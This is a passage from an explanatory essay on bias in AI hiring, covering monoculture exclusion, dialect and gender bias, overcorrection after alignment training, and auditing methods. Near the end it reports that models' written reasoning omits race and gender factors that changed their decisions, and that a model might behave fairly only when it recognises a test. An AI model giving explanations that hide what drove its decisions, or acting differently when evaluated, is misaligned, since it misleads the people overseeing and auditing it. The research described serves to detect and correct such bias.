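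Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés for real job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using a random mix of the models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Again, some of the applicants who got no interview were probably poor matches for the job.

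More recent models show the same tendency. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten companies, before and after alignment training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. If each model had independently rejected half of the applicants, about 1% would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% before alignment training and 17.3% after.

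Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers would want. The results on age are more troubling, and they are the clearest evidence here that separate models can share a social bias. The researchers varied the graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles, and the trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants but only 14.5% of the younger ones. Ability cannot explain the gap, because the profiles differed only in these dates and in the names, which varied in the same way for both age groups.

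### Whether human discrimination clusters too

Human discrimination is also clustered, though often by employer. In a study published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. According to Bone and colleagues, applicants with distinctively Black names got callbacks about 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names, and the gap varied greatly between employers. A Black applicant whom one company treated unfairly might therefore be treated fairly by another.

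Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed these data to see whether some invented applicants failed everywhere. They counted résumés as one applicant if they matched on name, sex, age group and several other details. The number of applicants who failed everywhere was about what one would expect if the employers had decided independently, unlike in the pymetrics data.

This comparison probably makes human employers look more independent than they are. The economists designed the résumés to be about equally appealing apart from the details they were testing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judge ability similarly will often reject the same people. Employers can also make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Someone with an unfamiliar accent may therefore get much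 the same reaction at every interview, even when employers use no software.

### The fixed number of jobs

A shared model does not change how many jobs there are, and this is the most direct reply to the worry about exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere will move down its list. Independent decisions seem to help the candidate in the ten-employer example partly because the example leaves out how many posts each employer can fill.

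They also deny that a shared algorithm is generally more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole social group. Suppose that two firms hire in turn from three candidates, A, B and C, and that we know nothing about how the firms rank the candidates. If the firms share one ranking, C is left out in two of the six possible orders, or one-third. If each firm has its own ranking, C is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders, which is also one-third. With separate rankings, C can lose even if both firms think well of her, for example if each ranks her second and their first choices differ.

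The answer changes if we know more about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group when there are too few jobs, while a mixture may not. If none does, a shared algorithm will not exclude any group entirely, but a mixture still might. Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to prefer one assumption to another. For age, however, the ten language models provide some evidence. If most models mark down older applicants, employers who switch from varied human judgements to models may become more uniformly biased, even if they use different models.

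Creel focuses on whether anyone considers an application at all. In later work, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, she argues that people who never get past the screening software could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would give more people a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a chance of being considered is worth little if it does not change who gets the job. They add that the best-qualified people may have stronger claims to the jobs, so fairness need not require giving more people a chance.

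I would put the remaining disagreement in terms of time.

A good candidate whom independent employers misjudge this year may have better luck next year, but a shared model will keep misjudging her until somebody changes it or her record changes. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm updates its rankings as people gain experience, and that a mixture of algorithms can also leave the same person out year after year. That is true, but new experience is hard to gain without a job, and it does not help if the model penalizes something the candidate cannot change, as apparently happened to Behm.

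A shared model benefits some applicants. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the people who got offers tended to get several, so they could choose the job they liked best. People who could send out many applications also gained less from doing so. Sending thirty applications instead of one made getting a job about seven times as likely if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same language model.

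### Predictions that shape the next data

A biased decision can also affect the data from which a later model learns, as in LaCroix's example of predictive policing. Suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime, and that each of 50 patrols records two crimes a month wherever it goes. Last month's records show 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south. If the police divide their patrols in the same proportion, 30 go north and 20 go south, the new records again show 60 and 40, and the false difference persists. If they instead send 40 patrols north because it appears to have more crime, the difference grows to 80 against 20.

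Better crime data would not fully solve the problem. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that even accurate predictions may lead police to observe more crimes and make more arrests without preventing any. To reduce crime, the police need to know how patrols affect it, and finding out takes experiments.

A police chief with a paper map could create the same loop. A model may make the loop harder to break, because officers and the public may treat its predictions as an objective measure of crime.

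Hiring can produce a less visible loop. If a model ranks a good candidate low and nobody hires her, employers never discover the mistake, and the model gets no data on her work. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. In their simulations, firms with separate information learned more about which candidates were good than firms with the same information, because their different mistakes led them to try different people. The problem can particularly affect minorities. In a study they cite, which used data from a large American company, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates with uncertain estimates chose a more diverse group than algorithms that simply picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

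People who work with a model may also pass its bias on, though the evidence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which employers who followed an algorithm's advice found better or less conventional applicants, and a 2024 study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. If recruiters come to share a model's preferences, their decisions will look like independent human judgement when a developer uses them to train the next model. The pymetrics method could create a similar loop even if recruiters' preferences stayed the same, because employees hired on one model's recommendation could later serve as the examples of success for another.

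### Corrections at scale, and standardisation before AI

Scale can spread corrections as well as mistakes. If a thousand managers undervalue older applicants, somebody has to persuade each of them, but one change to a shared model affects every firm that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find when results depend on one ranking than when they depend on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. The health-care tool supports their view, because a single change of label removed most of the measured bias.

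They also suggest that one shared model could combine the judgements of many. In their simulations, a model that averaged all the firms' estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately. They admit it would be expensive to build, since someone would still have to collect all those estimates.

These benefits depend on someone looking for the bias and having the power to correct it. The pymetrics figures passed the usual test until outside researchers broke them down by position. A vendor may also have little reason to correct bias against applicants if its clients, the employers, are satisfied.

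Uniform decisions are also much older than AI. Bureaucracies introduced common rules and forms so that how a person was treated would depend less on which official she met. Under redlining, a family in the wrong neighbourhood could expect one lender after another to turn it down. The two aptitude tests that Duke Power used also featured in another case, so a standard test can exclude the same people from several employers without any machine learning.

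Machine learning makes such uniformity cheaper and extends it to judgements that organisations once left to individuals, such as the first reading of a résumé. It can also make the uniformity harder to avoid. An employer in the 1960s who distrusted a test could rely on interviews instead. An employer who now switches from one company's language model to another's may still reject many of the same people, because the most accurate models also make the most similar errors.

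## Whether language models copy human bias or acquire their own

If language models inherit human prejudice, they should favour and disfavour the same groups as people do, by similar amounts and in similar situations. Researchers can test this by giving models the experiments that social scientists designed for people. The answer depends partly on which people they compare the models with. A model learns from what people write, and people may write about a group differently from how employers treat its members.

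### What employers do now

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses a 2023 review of 169 hiring experiments as its main human benchmark. The experiments came from several countries and covered 2005 to 2020. In the review, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer than applicants without a disability. Women got 4% more than men, so a model that copied the average employer would slightly favour women.

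The gaps look smaller in the United States. In 24 American experiments between 1989 and 2015, white applicants got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, so Black applicants got about 26% fewer. In the audit of 108 large companies by Kline, Rose and Walters, the shortfall was about 9%. In an American study of disability, employers expressed interest in disabled applicants 26% less often.

### Prejudice against a dialect

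The best evidence that models copy people concerns African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. The newest model was GPT-4.

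Three of the older models included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" among the adjectives they associated most strongly with African American English. Americans also chose these words often when researchers asked them to describe Black people in 1933. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty more often for murder defendants who used it. Yet when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked explicitly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive.

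Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes about speakers of African American English are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the surveys asked people openly about a racial group, while the models judged writers without being told their race. People may also react worse to the dialect than their survey answers suggest. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

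Newer models show the same prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in the dialect, by 30 percentage points on average. The gap for sounding professional was 77 points. Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts, constructed by applying features of the dialect systematically, so the gaps might be smaller for everyday writing.

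In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 real tweets in dialect and a standard English version of each. The models rated the dialect versions as less intelligent and less polite. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together, and grew again when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present this last result as contrary to the earlier work, in which naming the group had produced praise. But the models in the earlier work were asked about African Americans in general, while here they were judging a specific text labeled with its dialect.

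### Mistakes copied from the web

A model can also copy a false picture of the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined about 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Nine language models trained on internet text also associated women with youth. In GPT-2 Large, one of the nine, the more a social role was associated with men, the more it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

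The researchers then had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced, then gave their résumés lower scores. This shows how a stereotype can do harm before anyone compares applicants, for instance if a woman asks a chatbot to draft her résumé. Because the women's résumés were weaker, the result does not show that ChatGPT would score a woman lower than a man with an identical résumé.

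Pay is another area where models resemble people. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. The versions also differed in wording, for example describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When only the name, title and pronouns differed, the gap was less consistent across models.

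### Hiring decisions that go the other way

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the Kline, Rose and Walters audit for 14 models. It gave each model matched pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American job advertisements and asked whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points the original audit found at the same employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other 12 models tested for gender favoured women.

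Wang and colleagues tested more occupations and added disability. They had models repeatedly choose between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations, and each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. The table compares the results for 20 models after alignment training with the international figures for employers.

| Applicants compared | Employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
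| Women with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The sizes in the two columns are only roughly comparable, because an employer in an audit can call back both applicants or neither, while these models had to pick one. A 13% advantage means that a woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. The directions are clear, however. On race, the models' bias runs in the opposite direction from employers'. Models and employers both favor women and penalize disabled people, but the models favor women more and penalize disabled people much less.

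The preference for women also appears outside American settings. In Japan, women hold only about 11% of managerial posts, and nearly a third of recent job seekers surveyed in 2023 said they had experienced gender discrimination. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Relative to the case-to-case variation in the male–female difference, the effect was largest for GPT-4o (0.38) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34), and too small to distinguish from chance for Llama 3.3 (0.07).

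Women even scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, which is hard to explain if the models were copying Japanese employers' attitudes. But the résumés were American résumés that Claude had converted into Japanese, and none of the models came from a Japanese company. The survey is also weaker evidence than an audit, because it records what applicants believed had happened to them.

Other studies find that models follow occupational stereotypes. In a simulation of the Mexican labour market by Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), women applying to drive trucks scored higher when the researchers relabelled them as men, and men applying to be nurses scored higher as women. Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real Indian job advertisements, and eWeek reports that most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Wang and colleagues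 instead found an advantage for women that grew as wages rose. These two studies used different models, countries and prompts, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

### How much depends on the question

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 occupations. Each pair of résumés appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences in quality cancelled out. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. But when the same models scored the résumés one at a time, women's average advantage was negligible, and no model showed a significant difference.

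A small preference can produce both results. Suppose a model scores résumés in whole numbers out of ten, and its preference for women is equivalent to a tenth of a point. A man and a woman with identical résumés might both get 7, but if the model has to choose between them, the preference can make it choose the woman every time. A forced choice may therefore exaggerate how much a preference would matter between applicants who are clearly unequal. The forced choice cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in the Japanese study also favoured women when they scored one résumé at a time.

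Whether a model favors women or men can also depend on the type of decision. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo asked seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, whether to hire an applicant and what salary to offer. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most offered women lower salaries. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, compared with 16 cents among full-time American workers at the time.

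A second report, Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage. They picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When choosing someone for a layoff, an eviction or another bad outcome, they picked the man only 51.3% of the time. If the models favoured women in general, they should have picked men for bad outcomes about as often as they picked women for good ones.

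### Preferences for position and for a model's own prose

Some model biases have little to do with social groups. In Rozado's first study, the models chose whichever applicant came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a stronger effect than gender had. An employer who listed applicants alphabetically would therefore disadvantage people with names late in the alphabet, much as the Toronto school boards did.

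Models also prefer résumés they wrote themselves. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Simple interventions aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the effect by more than half.

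A recruiter may also prefer prose like her own, but she does not draft applications for thousands of strangers. A model's preference for its own prose cannot simply be a copy of an old human prejudice, since nobody could have favoured a particular chatbot's prose before the chatbot existed. The preference could still come from people if the model learned from them to value a certain kind of fluency and also writes that way. It would become a social bias if some groups were less likely to use, or be able to afford, the model that employers use.

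### Training text or overcorrection

Training text explains the dialect results well. People have long looked down on African American English, and little of it appears in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research estimating that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. Alignment training can add to the problem. It often uses a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones, and the same paper cites evidence that reward models tend to score the dialect lower.

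Training text is a less obvious explanation for why models favour Black applicants. Rozado suggests, but does not test, that the preference may come from the large amount of journalism and academic writing about correcting past injustice in that text. The more common explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained their models not to discriminate against women and minorities.

Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, from ten pairs of models before and after alignment training. The advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413% and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting points were small. Working backwards gives initial advantages of about 2.6% for women and 1.9% for Black applicants, and an initial penalty of about 3.4% for disabled applicants.

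Alignment training enlarged a slight existing preference for Black applicants in these models, rather than reversing a preference for white applicants. The models also gave almost no weight to qualifications before the training, and that weight then grew by 235% to 352%. Much of the change may come from the models learning to use the information they were given. The weight on gender and race grew by a somewhat larger percentage than the weight on qualifications, so some overcorrection is possible. The weight on disability grew by a smaller percentage, so a disability counted for less relative to a year of education after alignment training than before.

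*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also suggests that alignment training is not the whole explanation. It measured the expertise in models' output when prompts mentioned a demographic group and an occupation. Alignment training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same. GPT-3.5 still favoured white-sounding names, even though its developers had also trained it with human feedback. So if alignment training caused the reversal, companies must have changed how they did it after 2023. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it is hard to know what changed.

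Overcorrection does explain why the results depend so much on whether a name or a dialect indicates someone's race. In Törnberg's study, all 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding names, by 3 percentage points on average. Most of the models also rated people with Black-sounding names as more aggressive and less self-disciplined, and all 19 rated people who wrote in the dialect as much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers correct what is easy to check. Anyone can compare names such as Emily and Lakisha, as the 2004 audit did, but fewer people think to test a dialect.

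The disability penalty may have a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This shows a correlation across three groups in one model's data. To show that the examples cause the difference, researchers would have to change them and retrain the model.

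### Whether overcorrection is still human bias

Someone who thinks that machine bias is human bias can reply that people also cause overcorrection, because people write the guidelines, choose the examples and rate the answers. A model that favours women would then have learned its bias from its developers and raters instead of from employers.

The reply is correct about the cause, but it changes the claim. If "human bias" means any bias that results from human choices, then even the preference for the first applicant in a list may qualify, since people designed the models and chose how to train them. No hiring experiment could count against a claim that broad. The narrower claim, that models repeat the prejudices people already have, can be tested with hiring experiments. It fits the dialect results, but not the results for Black-sounding names in most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues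 tested.

Johnson's version of the continuity view fits these results better than the slogan that AI holds up a mirror to society. She argues that people and programs can pick up biases from examples in similar ways, which does not require the examples to be the same. A program trained on different examples can learn the opposite preference by the same process, so her argument does not predict which group a model will favour.

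Overcorrection also resembles institutional bias. Suppose a company tells its recruiters to stop rejecting people with Black-sounding names and checks their decisions only by name. The recruiters might begin to favour those names slightly and still turn away applicants who speak African American English on the phone. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting either result, and the company's checks would show no discrimination against Black applicants.

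## Whether bias is harder to detect in a machine than in a person

To detect a bias such as the one against a dialect, someone has to think to look for it and have a way to do so. Critics of automated decisions often call software a black box. Others answer that a human mind is harder to examine than any program.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in machine learning. A firm may keep its model secret, for instance to protect it from competitors. People may be able to see the code but lack the expertise to understand it. Or the model may combine so many details in such complex ways that even its developers cannot explain a decision in terms a person can follow. A court can order a firm to disclose its model, and an expert can explain code to a judge, but neither helps much when the model is this complex.

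The program at St George's gave explicit points for names and sex, so complexity was not the obstacle, yet the committee that reviewed it saw nothing wrong. The main obstacle with the health-care tool was commercial secrecy. A company's language model can present all three obstacles at once.

### The case that algorithms are easier to examine

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) accepts that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. It argues that proving discrimination doesn't require this, because an investigator can examine what went into the algorithm and then run it to see what comes out.

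Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often confuse. The "trainer" takes records of past workers and an objective, and produces the "screener", which scores new applicants. An investigator can test the screener by taking any rejected woman's application, changing her sex or adding a diploma, and seeing whether the score changes. The investigator can also examine three human choices behind the trainer: which outcome to predict, which facts to make available, and how to train the model, including on whose records. Kleinberg and colleagues show that these choices account for all the discrimination an algorithm of this kind can introduce. Any remaining gap reflects differences between the groups that existed before the decision.

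Suppose a firm's model predicts punctual attendance, and a woman the firm rejected suspects that it chose this objective to exclude mothers. The firm may say that it values punctuality above everything else, but years of performance reviews and promotions may show that it cared mostly about sales. An outside expert can also retrain the model on the same data. If the new version is clearly more accurate, the firm may have deliberately made its own model less accurate to hurt some group.

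A manager who says she hired people who seemed like "good workers" is harder to check for bias than a machine, because she may be lying or may not know what influenced her. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. The subjects denied that the other people had affected them, however the researchers put the question.

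Statistics can't always fill this gap. If a firm has filled a job ten times in five years and considers 20 qualifications, there are too few cases to show whether it treats equally qualified men and women alike. Courts may also want proof about a particular decision. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented evidence that Georgia imposed death sentences more often when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court held that this did not prove discrimination in his own case.

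The economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both the 2004 résumé audit and the 2019 study of the health-care tool. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the work they took. For the audit, the researchers collected job advertisements every day, faxed invented résumés, set up phone numbers with voice mail and waited months for replies. They could then show that employers discriminated on average, but not that any particular firm had. The researchers who studied the health-care tool could see what it would do with each of many thousands of patients, without using deception.

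They could also find the cause, because the tool's objective was written down. In a talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) points out that nobody could have looked up what the employers' hiring managers were trying to maximise, and the managers may not have known themselves.

The comparison is uneven because the researchers could look inside the health-care tool but could only contact the employers from outside, as any applicant would. Mullainathan says in the talk that researchers very rarely get to study such an algorithm from the inside.

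### Records and access

Human decisions also become easier to examine when people keep good records. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers had to record their reasons and the circumstances on a form after every stop. Using the 2008 and 2009 stops, the researchers estimated how likely a person with given details was to be carrying a weapon. They then checked whether officers in 2010 and 2011 had frisked people with the same estimated risk equally often.

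Officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white pedestrians with the same risk. The usual statistical method, which adjusts for everything on the form, found a gap of only 3 to 4 points. It adjusts for details such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for such a detail treats it as a good reason for a frisk and hides any bias that enters through it.

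Police learned whether someone had a weapon only if they frisked that person, so the risk estimates may be wrong. But the gap remained large even when Jung and colleagues allowed for errors averaging half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons. The study does not show what any officer was thinking, but its method works equally well for people and algorithms. This suggests that much of the advantage Kleinberg and colleagues see in algorithms comes from having records. Another advantage of algorithms is that researchers can rerun a decision with a single detail changed.

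Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage depends on conditions the law does not yet guarantee. Firms would have to store the trainer, the screener and the training data, and let investigators use them. This is hard for systems such as those in online advertising, which retrain so often that earlier versions may not survive. Mullainathan adds that a well-funded regulator would need trained auditors. He compares this with financial markets, where firms keep detailed records for regulators without giving up their commercial secrets. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. In a later paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), they also say the benefit depends on changes to law and regulation.

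Their argument also fits chatbots less well, because it concerns models trained to predict one outcome, such as sales, from past cases. An employer who asks a chatbot to screen résumés hasn't chosen an outcome for it to predict, and the chatbot was trained on a large part of the web. An investigator can still change the name on a résumé and run the chatbot again, but knowing that it was originally trained to predict the next piece of text explains little about why it rejected someone.

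Several sources suggest that outsiders rarely get access to hiring systems, though nobody seems to have counted how often they do. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) cites an earlier review by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors gave limited evidence of fairness, in forms that were hard to compare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites secrecy about commercial products as a recurring problem. According to *Pramana* (2026), the auditor of a closed system may have to reconstruct applicants' scores from logs even where a law requires an audit, as in New York City. The pymetrics study, in which outsiders did get access, is an exception.

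Access to one tool may not be enough to detect bias in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* distinguishes how a tool behaves from how the whole hiring process affects applicants. Employers can buy separate products to write job advertisements, read résumés, score video interviews and predict who will stay. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) examines how bias can pass from one part of such a chain to another. An employer may find a gap between groups in who gets hired without knowing which supplier's product caused it.

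However, outsiders can do a good deal of testing without permission. *Applied and Filtered* describes a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues, who found that women saw fewer online advertisements for highly paid jobs than men did. Language models are even easier to test because many are open to anyone. Gao and colleagues ran more than 24,000 paired applications through each of their models, far more than the 2004 audit sent to employers.

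But such results can quickly go out of date, and an employer who relies on them may misjudge a newer model. GPT-3.5 favored white-sounding names, but by 2024 OpenAI's models favored Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and by 2026 they showed no significant gap.

### Bias that simple tests miss

A fair test result may not hold in use, even if the model stays the same. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic examined this problem in hiring for their 2025 paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

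One study used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. The models had to decide whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as harming them.

The instructions seemed to work in the simple version of the test, where the four open models showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's or General Motors' public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

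With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. When the commercial models could answer only yes or no, the text about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their answers before giving them, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible, but the bias stayed about the same size when they removed that language. The direction fits the results for names in the previous section, although this experiment does not show what caused it.

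The study covered one occupation and two pairs of groups, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. But it and two later studies give good reason to distrust a simple test that finds no bias. Gerszberg and colleagues found that instructions against gender bias often failed to reduce it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés adapted to Singapore. Languages revealed applicants' ethnicity and hobbies revealed their gender, and the models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men over Malay and Indian women. The results varied so much between models that the paper recommends a separate audit for each use.

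People also behave differently in different settings, but a résumé audit observes employers at their ordinary work, when they don't know they are being tested. A prompt with an invented company and two matched candidates may look much less like ordinary use. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model that recognises a test may answer fairly only because it is being tested, and that its behaviour alone may not reveal this. They do not show that this happened in their experiment.

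### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, may not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models in settings where the models' decisions were biased, and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns. Again, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One of these résumés described a long military career in information technology. When the applicant was named "Tamika Williams", the model described the experience as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected "Todd Baker", citing the same background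 and an outdated résumé format.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such cases. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests traits that might affect decisions. Another program writes two versions of many applications, one with the trait and one without, and the model under test judges both. The method reports a hidden bias if the trait makes a statistically significant difference to the model's decisions but the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

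The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the familiar hiring preferences for women and Black applicants, and effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with the same level of debt, the debt was decisive in the reasoning for one version but outweighed by good credit in the reasoning for the other.

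This method reduces the need to guess in advance which groups a model might treat differently. But the biases it finds are systematic preferences, which are not necessarily unfair. A preference for Spanish speakers, for example, may be reasonable for some jobs. The results also show that a model's written reasoning can reveal some biases. When a trait was left off a model's list of hidden biases, this was usually because the model's reasoning had cited the trait too often for it to count as hidden.

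People also give unreliable reasons for their decisions. The subjects in Latané and Darley's experiments left out something that had influenced them, and a recruiter who prefers Todd to Tamika may sincerely say that Todd's experience was more relevant. Psychologists have long argued that people construct many of their explanations afterwards, and Karvonen and Marks suggest something similar about models. If a model needs to work through a hard problem step by step, its written steps may reflect how it reached the answer. But it can easily judge a résumé without such steps, so its explanation may be only a plausible justification.

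When a model's explanation omits a factor that influenced its decision, investigators can expose the omission more directly than they could with a person. They can give Claude the same résumé under another name, and repeat the test to check that any change in the decision was not due to chance. A recruiter who sees the same résumé twice will probably remember it. The greater risk with a model may be that people mistake its explanation for a record of how it made the decision.

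Asking people to review a model's recommendations may not solve the problem. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

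### Looking inside a model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's internal processing. Each layer of a language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that differ in some respect, such as the race a name suggests, tend to produce activations that differ along a particular direction in this space.

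To find the race direction at one layer, the researchers gave the model short invented decision scenarios about Black and white people. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies. They then scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction $u$. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the two group averages. The neutral point $b$ lies halfway between them along that direction:

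$$b=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

The angle brackets measure how far an activation extends along $u$. When the model later reads a résumé, the method replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u.$$

Suppose scenarios about Black people average 6 along the race direction and scenarios about white people average 2, which makes the neutral point 4. If Tamika's résumé gives 5.5 and Todd's gives 2.5, the method sets both to 4 and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

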